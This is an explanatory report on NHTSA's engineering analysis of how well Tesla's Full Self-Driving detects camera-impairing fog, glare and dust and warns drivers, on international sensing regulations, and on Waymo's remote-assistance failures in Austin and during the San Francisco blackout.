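The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) describes it as a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

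In November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, under an order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving such systems. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not state one.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the alleged defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the alleged defect was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. These are different faults, since a car that drives badly in fog but warns its driver in good time has only the first.

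On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would be September 2027. The agency now counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and is examining six more recent incidents.

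### No warning, a late warning and a weak one

A degradation warning can fail in several ways that look the same in a crash report. Suppose low sun is blinding the camera of a car that is driving at 90 km/h and will hit a stopped vehicle in eight seconds. The times in this example count from that moment.

| | System recognises the glare | Alert appears | Driver notices the alert | Time left to act |
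|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working warning | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| No detection | Never | Never | Never | None |
| Late detection | 6.5 s | 7 s | 7.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Weak alert | 2 s | 3 s | 7 s | 1 s |

The driver probably crashes in each of the last three cases, but the remedies differ. If the system never detects the glare, it needs a better monitor or another sensor. If it detects the glare too late, a lower alarm threshold might help but would also cause more false alarms. If the alert is too weak, it needs a different colour, sound or vibration, and a better monitor would not help.

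NHTSA's findings cover the first two failures. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. That wording makes it impossible to tell from the published documents how many crashes involved each failure. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector and the warning both failed.

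In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In a letter dated July 2, 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected safety. The agency has not found that the change contributed to a crash. A quieter alert can be sensible if most alarms are false and a louder one follows when the evidence is stronger. But a driver will notice a silent message only by looking at the screen, and a Level 2 driver is supposed to be looking at the road.

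A car may also detect a problem without warning the driver. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla to classify the alerts before each crash as visual, visual with sound, or not shown to the driver.

### What nine crashes cannot show

NHTSA's case is based on crashes, and when a warning works, there is usually no crash to investigate. The table shows two hypothetical fleets. In both, drivers warned in time never crash, and 1% of the others do.

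| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters with fog, glare or dust | 90,000 | 1,800 |
| Driver warned in time | 89,100 (99%) | 900 (50%) |
| Driver not warned in time | 900 | 900 |
| Crashes | 9 | 9 |

The warning is excellent in fleet A and poor in fleet B, but a regulator who sees only crashes would find nine in each. The nine Tesla crashes show that the warning can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often it worked, how often it was false, or whether drivers would have reacted to an earlier warning.

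Dividing nine by 3.2 million cars would not give a meaningful rate either, because some owners rarely use FSD. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures could be used to calculate a crash rate per mile, but the relevant rate is per mile in fog or glare, which Tesla could calculate only if it also knew the visibility on each drive.

The count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all such crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's automatic reporting also receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, so the most severe crashes may be the ones it misses. NHTSA has looked at more reports than the nine it counts. According to Tesla's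 *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the agency asked in December 2025 for data on 22 incidents.

The number also depends on definitions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) counted a crash if FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds, which leaves out a crash if the driver took control 20 seconds before it. Both letters limit the investigation to conditions that the car "cannot clear", and note that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about rain or darkness, although detectors often do badly in both.

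### Tesla's position

Tesla's main argument is that the driver is in charge. In October 2024, Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported that the company had repeatedly said the system can't drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla has made the same argument to regulators and in court, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. At a briefing in April 2024, Tesla told NHTSA that it gives drivers this message in its owner's manual, on its screens and in its YouTube video.

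This correctly describes the driver's legal role at Level 2 but leaves open whether the warning works. A driver can see fog through the windscreen but can't see how much it impairs the cameras, and glare that blinds a camera may hardly bother a driver using a sun visor. In the simulator study with the heartbeat display, drivers without the display did not pay significantly more attention as the fog thickened.

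NHTSA also doubts that the message is consistent. In May 2024 it told Tesla that the company's social media posts conflicted with that message, citing examples such as a repost about a man who had FSD drive him to hospital during a heart attack. The July 2026 letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each one implies that the system is more capable than it is.

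Tesla's second argument is that it has improved the technology. It says the update it began in June 2024 may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and doesn't claim even a possible effect on the other six. This claim is weak because "may have affected" does not mean "would have prevented", and because Tesla made the assessment itself after the crashes. Nine crashes is also such a small sample that, even if they were randomly selected, the true share the update may have affected could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

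NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said a new method, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the method uses the sensor's raw measurements, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. It would not help with saturated pixels, or with fog or dust in the air. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated degradation detection system or when Tesla had deployed it.

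The third argument concerns radar. Musk told Electrek, in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. He thinks ordinary radar adds more noise than information and so makes the car less safe. Conflicting sensors are a real problem, but Electrek says suitable radars are now widely available, so his point about missing hardware is out of date.

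### Where the case stands in December 2026

In one of the July letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss.

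Other requests would be more useful for judging the warning itself. NHTSA wants to know:

- how long the system takes from the moment an obstruction comes into view until it recognises the problem, and from there until it alerts the driver and until it disengages
- which confidence value triggers each alert, and whether the driver can switch the alert off
- how many true and false alarms two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", produced in tests, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust their data contained
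- which conditions the system cannot recognise at all
- what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether this caused the system to overlook more real problems.

Full answers would provide much of the information missing from the nine crashes. The counts of true and false alarms would give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, at least for Tesla's own test data, and the time intervals would show whether the system detected the problem late or alerted the driver late.

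Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, extended the deadline to September 23 for eight requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes and the full list of alerts. Answers about the alert's colour and chime, the time intervals and the alarm counts were still due on August 12. The memo appears to be the latest public filing in the case. There is no sign of a recall or a closing decision, so the engineering analysis was probably still open in early December 2026.

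The public may never see Tesla's answers to NHTSA. In December 2024, Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first response confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could copy its technology and that others could use the material to smear its brand. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one later response has no public version. In a case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions are confidential, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

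This secrecy also makes newer crashes hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in redacted federal records. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes for reasons Tesla redacted. Neither report links the crashes to poor visibility.

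### US rules

NHTSA is pursuing Tesla under its general power to act against safety defects. It can demand information, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer, and it can seek a recall. It doesn't have to show that Tesla broke a technical standard for degradation warnings, and none applied to FSD. In October 2024, Sentinel Colorado reported that no federal regulations dealt specifically with autonomous vehicles, although such vehicles had to meet broader safety rules.

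Federal Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, covers a simpler system than autonomous driving. It makes automatic emergency braking compulsory for new cars, originally from September 2029. The braking system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, and show the driver a warning light. The standard sets the speeds at which a car must avoid a collision in tests, but not what share of blocked sensors the system must detect.

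### UN rules

Many other countries apply UN regulations, under which an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 driving on motorways, has the most precise requirements for sensing. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the car can detect other vehicles, and the minimum distance rises with the system's maximum speed:

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range |
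|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

Weather can shorten this range, so the system must detect the loss and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. After a takeover request, it must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre.

A tester can measure all these distances and times, but the car's safety still depends on its own estimate of how far it can detect objects, and the regulation doesn't specify how accurate that estimate must be. Suppose fog cuts the real range from 150 metres to 60. If the car detects the drop, it can slow to about 80 km/h, the speed that matches 60 metres in the table. If it still estimates 150 metres, it may continue at 130 km/h and reach a stopped vehicle 1.7 seconds after first detecting it. The manufacturer has to describe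 its strategy for such conditions to the approval authority, which assesses it, but no rule requires the car to detect, say, 95% of such drops within two seconds.

Level 2 systems such as FSD come under the less strict Regulation No. 171, which allows for a system not recognising some environmental conditions. A compliant car may therefore give a European driver no warning in fog.

The global rules for fully automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 instead rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The forum's preparatory guidelines from 2024 call for a system to recognise the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and to detect when one of these conditions no longer holds or when a fault impairs its driving. A manufacturer could cite a measured catch rate for fog as evidence of this, but the guidelines do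 not require one. A global technical regulation becomes law in a country only when that country adopts it.

### ISO 21448 and Chinese standards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A typical example is a camera that works as designed but is blinded by the sun, so the car fails to see a pedestrian. Developers who follow the standard identify their system's weaknesses and the "triggering conditions" that expose them, reduce the risk, and show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

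A developer who follows the standard should find out how the detector behaves in low sun and whether the monitor detects any loss of performance. But each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow the standard and set very different limits on missed warnings. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Under China's recommended standard for automated driving systems, GB/T 44721 of 2024, a system should recognise whether its operating conditions are met. The country's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 cars in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft places much emphasis on driver monitoring, such as checking whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

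None of these texts appears to set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for a car's reports about its own sensing. Regulators could, for example, require an alert within two seconds in at least 95% of test runs into fog with visibility below 100 metres, and allow no more than one false alert in ten hours of ordinary driving. A test centre with artificial fog could check the first limit, but checking the second would require recordings from many cars on real roads. Regulators would need to set both limits together, because a car could pass the first test by warning constantly or the second by never warning at all.

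## Questions from driverless cars to remote staff

A driverless car has no driver to warn when its software is unsure, so it can send a question to a remote assistant instead. A question is more specific than a degradation warning because it identifies the information the car needs. Asking helps only if the answer is right and arrives in time. In two incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, one answer was wrong and many others came late.

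### When a car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, a remote assistant answers, and the car continues to drive itself. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path for the car's software to evaluate.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks send requests for help in situations such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars stop and submit a plan for approval. May Mobility's cars request approval before doing anything outside their pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

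None of the companies says that a confidence score, calibrated or not, triggers the questions, and some triggers may be fixed rules. Waymo's letter says that its cars ask in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so a question doesn't prove that the car's confidence was low. A car can also make a serious error without asking a question, because it won't ask about a pedestrian it has completely missed.

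All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The number of requests alone would be hard to interpret, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. It would be more useful to know how often a car requested help when it would otherwise have made a mistake, and how often it made a mistake without requesting help. These figures would correspond to a monitor's catches and misses.

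### A wrong answer in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

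The error happened in clear weather and daylight, so fog or darkness can't explain it. The car had correctly stopped and sent a question about the fact that mattered, but the wrong answer led it to drive on.

The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The Waymo assistants whom the senator's report describes as lacking US licences work overseas, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. (A median does not rule out a much longer delay in one case.)

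Remote answers also don't explain all of Waymo's violations near school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces earlier incidents to the cars' own software. After a car stopped for a bus, its software could determine that the car was in the way and make it drive on. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin.

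In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether that update had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet determined what caused the violations, so the public doesn't know how many involved a wrong answer from remote staff. The NTSB's final report is probably not due before 2027. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

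#### Treating the answer as evidence

Every company told the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can sensibly reject advice that conflicts with something it detects, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. Rejecting a wrong answer is harder when the car asked for help because it could not answer the question itself.

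The car could treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose it puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, which is odds of 9, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" changes the odds to

9 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.18,

or a probability of 16%. If passing the bus wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1%. It should therefore stay where it is and ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce the probability to 0.4%, provided that the two assistants make errors independently. They may not if both watch the same unclear video.

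This works only if the car's estimate is calibrated for the unclear cases in which it asks, not just on average over all the buses it meets.

### Late answers in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer. Some signals had gone dark by noon, but requests did not clearly exceed their usual volume until about 5 pm.

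Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, which summarised a city hearing held in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

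The authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since one car can stop several times. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars, and Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

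Koopman told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a rule in the software made the cars send questions to remote staff. Each question might have been sensible if only one car had been sending them.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation either. Axios reports that the outage also affected mobile phone networks. Smith speculated soon afterwards in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars might have lost their connections or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

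### How many people the questions occupy

The number of assistants that a fleet keeps busy is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per answer / 3,600.

If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, they occupy about 8 people. If each asks twelve times an hour, they occupy 100. (These rates are invented, since Waymo does not publish the real ones.)

On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and a burst pipe in another. If each car averages one request an hour, 1,000 cars send about 17 a minute, and random variation usually changes that by only about four either way. A few spare assistants can handle this variation. In a blackout, many cars need help at the same time for the same reason, so the peaks no longer average out.

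The next table shows what happens if too few people are on duty. It assumes that each of the 1,000 cars would send a question every five minutes if replies were always prompt, and that a car waits in place until someone replies.

| Assistants | Answers per minute | Cars waiting for an assistant | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Few | Short |
| 70 | 140 | 300 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 500 | 5 minutes |
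| 10 | 20 | 900 | 45 minutes |

Ten assistants would be enough on an ordinary day, but in the blackout most of the queue would form within about 15 minutes. It would stop growing only because nearly all the cars would already be in it.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to match. That works for a busy Friday evening, but a forecast based on ordinary days won't predict a substation fire. Keeping 100 people ready for such a fire would leave about 90 of them idle most of the time.

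Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its service, and that it would now send cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should help in the next blackout, but fog or a flood could produce a similar surge in requests. A good performance monitor could make the surge worse, because every car that detected the fog might request help within the same few minutes.

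Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how long the answer takes. A confirmation that takes five seconds may be worth having even if the car is 99% confident. If it takes 45 minutes, the car should usually rely on its own judgement or get off the road. Cars therefore need an estimate of the wait before they send a question.

### What the assistant should see

Waymo's assistants can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. Zoox's staff can also see the car's planned actions. The video matters most because the three-dimensional picture can contain the same mistakes as the car's perception, and may not show a stop arm that the detector has missed.

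An assistant who is about to answer "No" has good reason to look again if shown that the car's own estimate is a 90% chance of "Yes". But assistants could rely too much on the estimate, as they could on targets. If an assistant merely repeats it, a car that combines the assistant's answer with its own estimate counts the same evidence twice.

As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could answer from the video first and see the car's estimate only if it differs from that answer. This would take extra time only in the cases most likely to contain an error. The seven companies' letters give no error rates for assistants' answers, so they cannot be used to compare this design with current ones.

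The assistant should also know how urgent the question is. Waymo judges its assistants by correctness and handling time, and they answer in seconds on average. A car that has stopped for a school bus can safely wait longer, so the screen could show that there is no hurry. It should also offer "I can't tell" as an answer, which would leave the car stopped. In its account, the NTSB doesn't say whether the assistant in Michigan had that option.

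### When no answer comes

Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if an assistant doesn't respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's and Nuro's cars enter a safe state if they lose their connection, and Waymo says its cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Most of these promises concern a lost connection, but according to Waymo, the problem in San Francisco was an answer that came too late. A car therefore also needs a deadline after which it stops waiting.

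The right action then depends on the question. At a dark traffic signal, the car could follow the four-way stop rule if it can see the junction clearly, and otherwise turn off and park. At a school bus, it should stay put until the stop arms fold back. If cones block the road, it could take another route.

Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor default, even though it may protect the car. According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. He wants SAE's definitions to set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the safe state that a Level 4 car must reach without help.

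A company can also act before the queue gets long. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo eventually suspended its service during the blackout and told its cars to park. Once a queue exists, a car that blocks an ambulance or ten other robotaxis should get its answer first. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting requests are inadequate and could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

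Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.
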